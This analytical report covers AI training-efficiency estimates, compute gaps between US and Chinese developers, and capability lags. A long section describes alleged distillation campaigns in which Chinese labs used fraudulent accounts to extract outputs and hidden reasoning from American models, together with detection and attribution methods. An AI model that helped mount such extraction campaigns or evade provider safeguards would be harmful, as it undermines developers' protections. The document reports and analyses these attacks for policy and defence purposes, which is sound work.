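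The effective quantities are the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining.

The equation assumes that all developers working at the same time had equally good methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that this is false. The essay cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the real rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls that argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

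Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks, then fitted:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three Llama families, each of which used the same data and methods throughout, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential shows that a year of better methods raised capability as much as using about 6 times more compute.

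The range is 1 to 50 because k depends on only 12 models. The first two Llama families imply 4- to 5-fold gains per year, but Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. The paper does not explain the difference.

MIRI estimated how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match a level of performance that someone has already reached. For each level on the benchmark index, it identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so a few unusual models can have a large effect. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

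Later models are also more likely to have been optimized for the benchmarks, and some were trained on the outputs of stronger models. MIRI's full post includes the benefit of long reasoning but not the compute it uses. MIRI's overall estimate is therefore more cautious, at a factor of 20 a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates that efficiency gains shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 per year. But in its regression, the whole gain came by the middle part, so a constant annual rate may be a poor guide to any particular year. The paper leaves out reasoning models, which appeared toward the end of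 the period.

The guess in Epoch AI's essay is that training efficiency, counting all stages of training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The author doubts that better algorithms alone could sustain that rate, because it would amount to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. For recent models, an estimate of 3 times a year is probably too low because it leaves out reinforcement learning, while 60 times is too high for progress at the frontier.

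### What a tenfold deficit means

These rates give a way to express a compute deficit as time:

years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual efficiency gain)

| Annual gain | Basis | Time equivalent to a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Dwarkesh Patel and Han's small models, 2019 to 2025 | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Combined benchmark scale | 1.3 years |
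| 16 times | Catching up with a known level, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | Catching up with a known level, weighted average | 7 months |

If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need methods 2.1 years ahead to match it. If their methods are equally good, the developer with less compute would reach its rival's present level in an estimated 2.1 years without adding compute.

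MIRI's rates apply only to catching up. A developer with a tenth of the compute might reproduce a known result within seven months, perhaps helped by distillation, but a seven-month lead in research wouldn't necessarily let it match the next model from the developer with more compute.

The delay shortens if the poorer developer's compute also grows. It would fall from 25 months to about 13 if that compute grew 177% a year, the rate Chinese officials report for national AI computing, and efficiency tripled each year. Training runs may grow more slowly than the national total, and the richer developer will also have advanced by then. Actual lags in test results are a better check than this formula.

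### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

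They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352, and balancing model size and data better would reduce it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

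The evidence that some gains appear only in large runs comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects in an essay to extrapolating it over about five orders of magnitude. Dwarkesh Patel and Han's low figure of 1.57 times a year is consistent with such gains, however, because their experiments were too small to show them.

If the finding holds at the frontier, a new method can widen the gap between rich and poor developers even when both adopt it. For example, if the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at one scale and by a factor of 5 at ten times that scale, a tenfold lead in physical compute would equal an almost 17-fold lead under the old method.

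It would also mean that part of the historical efficiency gain came from growing compute budgets. If export controls stopped a country's training runs from growing, it couldn't count on better methods for a threefold efficiency gain each year. It might still benefit from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

DeepSeek's result has encouraged the idea that Chinese laboratories use compute better than American ones. In one of the few broad comparisons, Mertens and colleagues estimated how well each developer's models score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after allowing for training compute and release date. The table shows their regression results converted to efficiency relative to DeepSeek. Large models are those with above-median compute among the ten main developers.

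| Developer | All models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 01.AI (China) | 10 | 0.6 |
| Meta (US) | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Google (US) | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft (US) | 27 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic (US) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI (US) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| xAI (US) | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Neither column shows a general Chinese advantage. Among large models, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, which roughly fits the comparison between V3 and Llama. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear more efficient than DeepSeek in both columns.

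The ranking is very uncertain. Meta is ahead of DeepSeek in one column and far behind it in the other. In the full sample, OpenAI's standard error is so large that the company's efficiency could be anywhere from a fifth to about 550 times that of the small developers used as the baseline. The large-model results imply that DeepSeek is over 100,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, presumably because of one or two weak Nvidia models.

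Mertens and colleagues had to use unofficial estimates of parameters and training tokens for closed American models. If those estimates are too low, the American companies will look more efficient than they are. The data also end in March 2025, so they miss most of the reasoning models that Chinese and American developers now compete on.

Knowing the developer isn't enough to predict how efficient its next model will be. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An analyst who assumed that every DeepSeek model would be as efficient as V3 would be generalizing from one of its best results.

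### Does scarcity help?

A shortage of chips gives a developer a strong reason to save compute. DeepSeek had to work with the slower connections between its H800s, while Meta had enough compute to train a large dense model even if a more efficient design was available.

The broader evidence for this explanation is weak. Mertens and colleagues found that companies that train larger models tend to be less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant. There is also a selection effect, since developers that ran short of compute and failed to find savings attract little attention.

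Even if scarcity produces better methods, the advantage may not last. DeepSeek published its design and released the model's weights, so an American laboratory could adopt the methods and use them with more compute. American companies publish less about their leading models, so Chinese developers have less to copy.

Companies can't copy everything from each other, because some know-how stays in-house. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific advantages improved the efficiency of small models about as much as shared progress did.

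A shortage of chips can also slow the search for new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A developer limited to small experiments might reject a method that works well only at scale. It could still test some ideas with little compute, such as new ways of filtering data, though a filter that helps a small model might not help a large one.

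### What compute still predicts

Compute predicts capability best over long periods and large differences in scale. According to Mertens and colleagues, it explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. In their data, the leading model's compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, far more than efficiency did. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a typical test score from 50% to about 69%, with guessing taken into account.

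The 5,000-fold figure may be too high. It relies on an unofficial estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the main cause of improvement at the frontier. But a tenfold difference in compute between two developers is small enough for better methods to offset, as DeepSeek showed.

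Compute predicts how many experiments a laboratory can run more directly than it predicts capability. A laboratory with 10^25 FLOP for research can run 1,000 trials of 10^22 FLOP each, or 10 trials of 10^24. With a tenth of that budget, it can run 100 of the smaller trials or one of the larger. Good researchers may choose better experiments, but they can't avoid all failures.

Compute also helps predict how widely a country can use AI, if the analyst knows roughly which models it runs. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B, although memory speed also limits output. For the same model, ten times as many similar chips can produce about ten times as many tokens.

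Reasoning makes the capacity to run models more important. If a model needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, it can solve only a tenth as many problems on the same chips. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute might match the rival's best test score but be able to run far fewer copies of its model for customers, cyber operations or AI research.

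## Capability copied from a rival's models by distillation

A developer can also look more efficient than it is if it uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American companies accuse several of China's leading developers of secretly distilling their models. If the accusations are true, some of the capability that these developers seem to get from little compute came from American compute, and forecasts based on their past efficiency could be too high.

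### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects questions or tasks that cover the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It checks the answers, for example by running any code they contain, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to produce the remaining answers to the same questions.

Distillation doesn't always take much data. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. The resulting 10,750 examples in two languages were enough to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

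A student learns more from each answer if the developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training reduces one of these two losses:

loss with full probabilities = −Σ p × ln q, summed over all possible tokens

loss with text alone = −ln q, for the one token the teacher wrote

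Suppose the teacher model gives a 60% probability to one next step in a proof and 40% to another. The student model can learn about both steps at once from the full probabilities, but a written answer shows it only one. Across many written answers, the steps appear in roughly those proportions, so text eventually provides the same information, but the student needs far more examples. Companies that keep their weights private normally return text and at most a few probabilities. The Chinese developers accused of distilling American models would therefore have worked mainly from text.

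The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, with reinforcement learning rewarding the high scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude in this way. A student trained on scores doesn't copy the teacher's text, so it may write quite differently and could find solutions the teacher would not have found.

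Laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about permission. According to The Straits Times, distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers face a similar complaint, that they train on other people's data without permission.

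### What a student can learn

Distillation works best for skills that a limited number of examples can demonstrate, such as a writing style, a way of setting out a solution, or the steps for using a software tool. Broad knowledge is harder to copy because the developer would have to ask the rival's model about every subject. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported involved about 151 million exchanges. Assuming each provided 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 755 billion, or 5% of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

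Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects measures against distillation to affect mainly post-training (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers refine how a model performs particular tasks.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distilled copies don't replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports his warning that such models can appear comparable to the originals on select benchmarks.

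Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distilled models became better at reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. Anthropic also found that distillation could help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no scores or training details for these experiments, so outsiders can't judge how large the gains were.

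It is also disputed whether a student model can surpass its teacher. Imitation alone is unlikely to achieve this, but a developer can train the student on the teacher's answers first and then switch to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved to pipelines that combine several such stages.

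### The allegations

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek. In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and a year later it told Congress that DeepSeek was using new methods to avoid detection, as Taipei Times (2026) reported.

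Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Google reported a separate attack on its Gemini model that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

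In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
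| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, cyber |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding and conversation |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly resold American models through a shell company to collect customers' exchanges with them.

Adding these figures to earlier ones without checking the dates could count some exchanges twice. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, a period that partly overlaps the one in the table. The counts also measure traffic, not training examples. In one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems.

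OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot is much thinner. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract model reasoning that the company normally hides from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity started at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation, and it didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded.

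Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the activity peaked, so only the low-volume activity in early July could have contributed to the released version.

### How strong the attribution is

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence by comparing internet addresses, account metadata and technical infrastructure, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also found that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fit the company's public product plans.

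This is a sensible way to attribute the traffic, but outsiders can't check it because the logs are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot.

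The American government supported the companies in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some details in the advisory don't match other sources. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its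 Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. These discrepancies don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to use the advisory to work out which teacher model contributed to which student.

DeepSeek's own publications give limited support to the claim of distillation. Mahmood pointed out in testimony to Congress that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve R1. External data could include the outputs of American models, but the phrase doesn't establish that.

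### Replies and government action

None of the three companies responded publicly at first to Anthropic's February accusations, according to TechInformed. Moonshot later denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture, Lin reports. In June, Alibaba did not respond when the state-run newspaper Global Times asked about the accusation against it. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

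American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to The Straits Times, the regulators defended it as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industrial uses but contain no instruction to distill American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where the line is between ordinary use of a foreign model and organized collection of its outputs.

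Bessent said on 23 July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. China threatened countermeasures in September (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). By mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The main official response so far has been the September advisory, which urges American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If companies alter their answers, the number of exchanges will overstate how much useful data the distillers obtained.

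### How distillation distorts an estimate

A student's training compute doesn't include the compute that went into its teacher. Suppose a developer trains a student with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the score of a baseline model that took 1.8 × 10^25. The developer appears to be 6 times as efficient as the baseline. But if it would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same score without a teacher, its own methods are only twice as efficient, and distillation accounts for the other factor of 3.

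The difference matters most in forecasts. If the developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, an analyst who assumes an efficiency of 6 will expect effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer loses access to its teachers, or no teacher is good enough to help a model of that size, the correct figure is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects MIRI's estimates of how quickly developers catch up, because some models in its data learned from stronger ones.

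Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would overstate what the student gained. Training Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, but a student that copied some of Grok 4's coding skills would not have acquired all the capabilities that compute produced. An analyst needs to know how much more compute the student's developer would have used to reach the same capability without a teacher.

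Adding the price of the outputs wouldn't solve the problem either. The September advisory calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost only $150,000. The outputs are valuable because an expensive model produced them, and the price per token reflects little of that expense.

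Distillation's overall contribution to China's AI progress is unknown. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure its contribution. An analyst who attributed every Chinese gain to distillation would probably underestimate what Chinese developers could do without it.

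### Separating copying from efficiency

Distillation probably matters most in post-training, so comparing models before that stage helps separate copied capability from the developer's own. DeepSeek compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B this way, so copied answers in post-training can't explain V3's good results in that comparison. They could still have contributed if DeepSeek included them in its pretraining data.

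Analysts can also test the student on unpublished problems. If it matches its teacher on public benchmarks but does much worse on these problems, it may have copied solution patterns without the underlying ability. Training on the benchmark questions would produce the same result, so the analyst should also check whether the student is weaker on skills that its developer had no obvious reason to distill.

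The most informative evidence would be how a lab's progress changes when it loses access to its rival's models. The delay of Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.5, may be an example. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That suggests Z.ai depended on American models to some extent, but the November limits on overseas compute could delay the release further.

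If Chan is right, losing access to teachers will mainly slow the smaller updates between flagship models, while losing compute will mainly delay large pretraining runs. Z.ai released one such update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built the update on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai can still make substantial progress despite the safeguards, although it could have collected the data it needed before they took effect.

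Timing can also help identify distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a developer's scores repeatedly jumped a few months after a rival's release, and only in the skills where that release had improved, distillation would be a likely explanation.

The companies that own the teacher models can see much more than outside analysts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so learned which skills MiniMax was working on. A government that received reports of such campaigns would have some evidence about unreleased models. But the companies' logs don't show how well the student model learned, and they miss data that a developer buys from someone else, as SenseTime allegedly did.

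### Testing a finished model

Analysts without access to those logs have to look for traces of the teacher model in the student model. The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. A Chinese model that answers "ChatGPT" or "Claude" may have been trained on that model's outputs, but it may also have learned the answer from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted on the web.

If, hypothetically, 60% of distilled models named a rival when asked who made them, and 30% of other models did too, that answer would be only twice as likely from a distilled model. An analyst who began with even odds would end up 67% confident that the model was distilled. A correct answer is even weaker evidence that a model was not distilled, since a developer can easily train or instruct it to give the right name.

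Comparing the models' outputs can provide stronger evidence. An analyst gives the suspected student, the suspected teacher and several unrelated models the same prompts, then measures how similar their wording is. A classifier can combine many small patterns, such as recurring phrases and list formatting, into a statistical fingerprint. Shared mistakes are especially useful because good models often agree on the right answer, but unrelated models are less likely to make the same unusual error.

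These tests need controls to show how often they raise false alarms. Models released before the suspected teacher are good controls because they can't have learned from it. If they resemble the teacher nearly as much as the suspected student does, the similarity probably comes from shared training data. The analyst should also include recent models with a known training history, since newer web text contains more chatbot output. Even a clear match wouldn't show whether the developer queried the teacher directly, bought transcripts, or used another model that had already learned from the same teacher.

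Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who were using certain coding tools. If this is true, an outsider testing either company's service could have measured Claude's ability and detected Claude's characteristic patterns, regardless of what the Chinese model had learned. An analyst can avoid this problem by running the model on separate hardware if the developer has published its weights.

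Output comparisons can also miss distillation. A student model trained on its own answers, with the teacher only grading them, might not clearly resemble the teacher in its wording or mistakes.

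## What papers and model releases reveal

Chinese developers often publish a technical report alongside a new model, describing how they made it. Outsiders mostly have to take the report on trust, but they can test the model itself if the developer publishes its weights.

### What a technical report contains

The most useful figures in a report are the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, which together give the training compute, as they did for DeepSeek-V3. The chip type and chip-hours show how large a cluster the developer needed and what fraction of its peak speed the cluster reached. Few reports contain all four, but an analyst can sometimes recover a missing one.

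In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but did not say which. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, inferred the likely type from Meituan's disclosure that each chip had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes and its 950 series at least 112, so Meituan probably used the older 910B, which has 64, or a comparable chip from another company.

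Meituan trained LongCat, which has about 48 billion active parameters, on more than 35 trillion tokens. That took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Cunningham estimates that the run used 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. He had to assume that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, because Meituan didn't disclose the speed, the length of the run or the failure rate. His calculation shows that Meituan could have trained the model on Chinese chips, as it claims, but doesn't prove that it did, and a Chinese company has good commercial and political reasons to credit Chinese chips.

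Vague wording can mislead as much as a missing number. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of its V4 model's training. "Training" could mean pretraining or post-training, and Cunningham considers most post-training much easier to run on Ascends. A reader who took it to mean pretraining would conclude that Huawei had solved problems that may still be holding it back.

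### Chang Guang's hardware table

Authors also inadvertently disclose details that matter to a foreign government. Chang Guang Satellite Technology operates Jilin-1, China's largest commercial satellite network. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a set of models the company built to interpret the network's images. Like many machine learning papers, it includes a table of the hardware used, which shows that training took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800 chips.

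Those chips amount to about 5 H100e. Even at their full 16-bit speed, they could have performed only about 6.5 × 10^22 operations in that time, about 2% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. The table shows that a company with military customers had restricted American chips, but it provides almost no evidence about China's ability to train frontier models.

CNBC reported on the paper in December 2026, 17 months after it appeared. Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* relays the report, which relied on documents collected by the private intelligence firm Tesari. In a stock exchange filing, Chang Guang called its technology "a critical component in building a global database of key military targets". CNBC also reported that Chang Guang had built a satellite that Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought and used to watch American bases.

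The satellite's connection with Iran is less certain than the chip count. Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* reports that the Financial Times had named a different Chinese company, The Earth Eye, as the satellite's builder. China's foreign ministry denied the newspaper's account.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke American law. Nvidia could sell A800s to Chinese commercial customers at times in 2022 and 2023, though not to military ones, and nobody has established when Chang Guang bought its chips. The paper's training images include mosaics from every quarter of 2023, so the 150 days probably began after that year ended. Washington had barred new sales by then, but Chang Guang could have bought the chips earlier. Nvidia says its deliveries to China complied with the rules, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that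 he didn't know how Chang Guang had come to use the chips.

The 16 chips are a minimum, because a paper normally lists only the hardware for the experiment it describes. Jilin-1's data also goes through a data center majority-owned by CapitalOnline, a cloud company with more than 20,000 AI chips, 90% of them from Nvidia. It is not known how many of those chips process Jilin-1's images. Publicizing a disclosure like this may lead other companies to leave the hardware table out of their papers.

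### The DeepSeek transcript

A leaked document can be more specific than a published paper, but it is harder to trust. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours privately answering questions from prospective investors, and a transcript then circulated online. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg's report is good evidence that the meeting took place, but it doesn't confirm every sentence in the transcript.

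According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. The two numbers are roughly consistent. At half an H100e per Ascend 950, 16,000 chips amount to 8,000 H100e, and at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, 4,000 Blackwells amount to 10,000. The ratio also makes it less likely that the transcript dropped a zero from 160,000, the number of Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia. With that many chips, it would take 40 of them to equal one Blackwell, which is far too many.

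Cunningham checked whether 16,000 chips could handle DeepSeek's workload. He estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they mostly ran the larger V4 Pro. The claim of 16,000 chips is therefore plausible, but 10,000 or 30,000 would be too. This kind of test can rule out an absurd number, but it can't confirm a plausible one, which is what anyone inventing a transcript would choose.

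Even an accurate transcript would only record what a founder told people he wanted money from. An analyst could look for supporting evidence elsewhere. For example, Cunningham estimates that the chips would draw about 23 megawatts, which is enough for a satellite search to find them if they are all at one site.

### Testing a released model

Governments now test Chinese models themselves. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented, so Z.ai couldn't have passed the questions to a stronger model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

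Small choices in the test setup affect a model's scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An analyst who skips this kind of tuning will underestimate the model.

A released model also shows what a given ability costs to run. The UK's AI Security Institute compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are list prices, which a developer can set below cost to win customers. With the weights, an analyst can measure how many chips the model needs and how fast they produce tokens.

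A model's compatibility with a chip doesn't show that its developer trained it on that chip. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* lists Blackwell chips as the supported hardware for Moonshot's flagship model, which is expected because Nvidia wrote the page and makes the chips. DeepSeek optimized V4 for Ascend chips, but this is better evidence that DeepSeek intends to serve customers on them than that it pretrained the model on them.

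### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the difference between two countries' models as a capability lag, the time between one side reaching a level of performance and the other side reaching it:

lag = release date of the later model − earliest date on which a leading model had scored at least as high

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to an index of benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI and CAISI name the earlier American models that a Chinese model most resembles. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has been through all three comparisons.

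| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

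A single model's estimated lag behind the frontier ranges from three to seven months, depending on the test. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months covers both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. In the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which wasn't at the frontier even then.

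Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three in an earlier Epoch AI comparison. The figure reflects China's lag only because the best open models are Chinese. Alibaba keeps some of its stronger models closed, but none of those in Epoch AI's data scored higher than Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

The scores behind such averages are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level, but K2.6's uncertainty interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score were 148.4, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have been ahead since August 2025, a lag of more than eight months. If it were 159.3, K2.6 would have been ahead of every American model available on the day it came out. Some of the error is common to all the models, so the lag is less uncertain than this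 range suggests.

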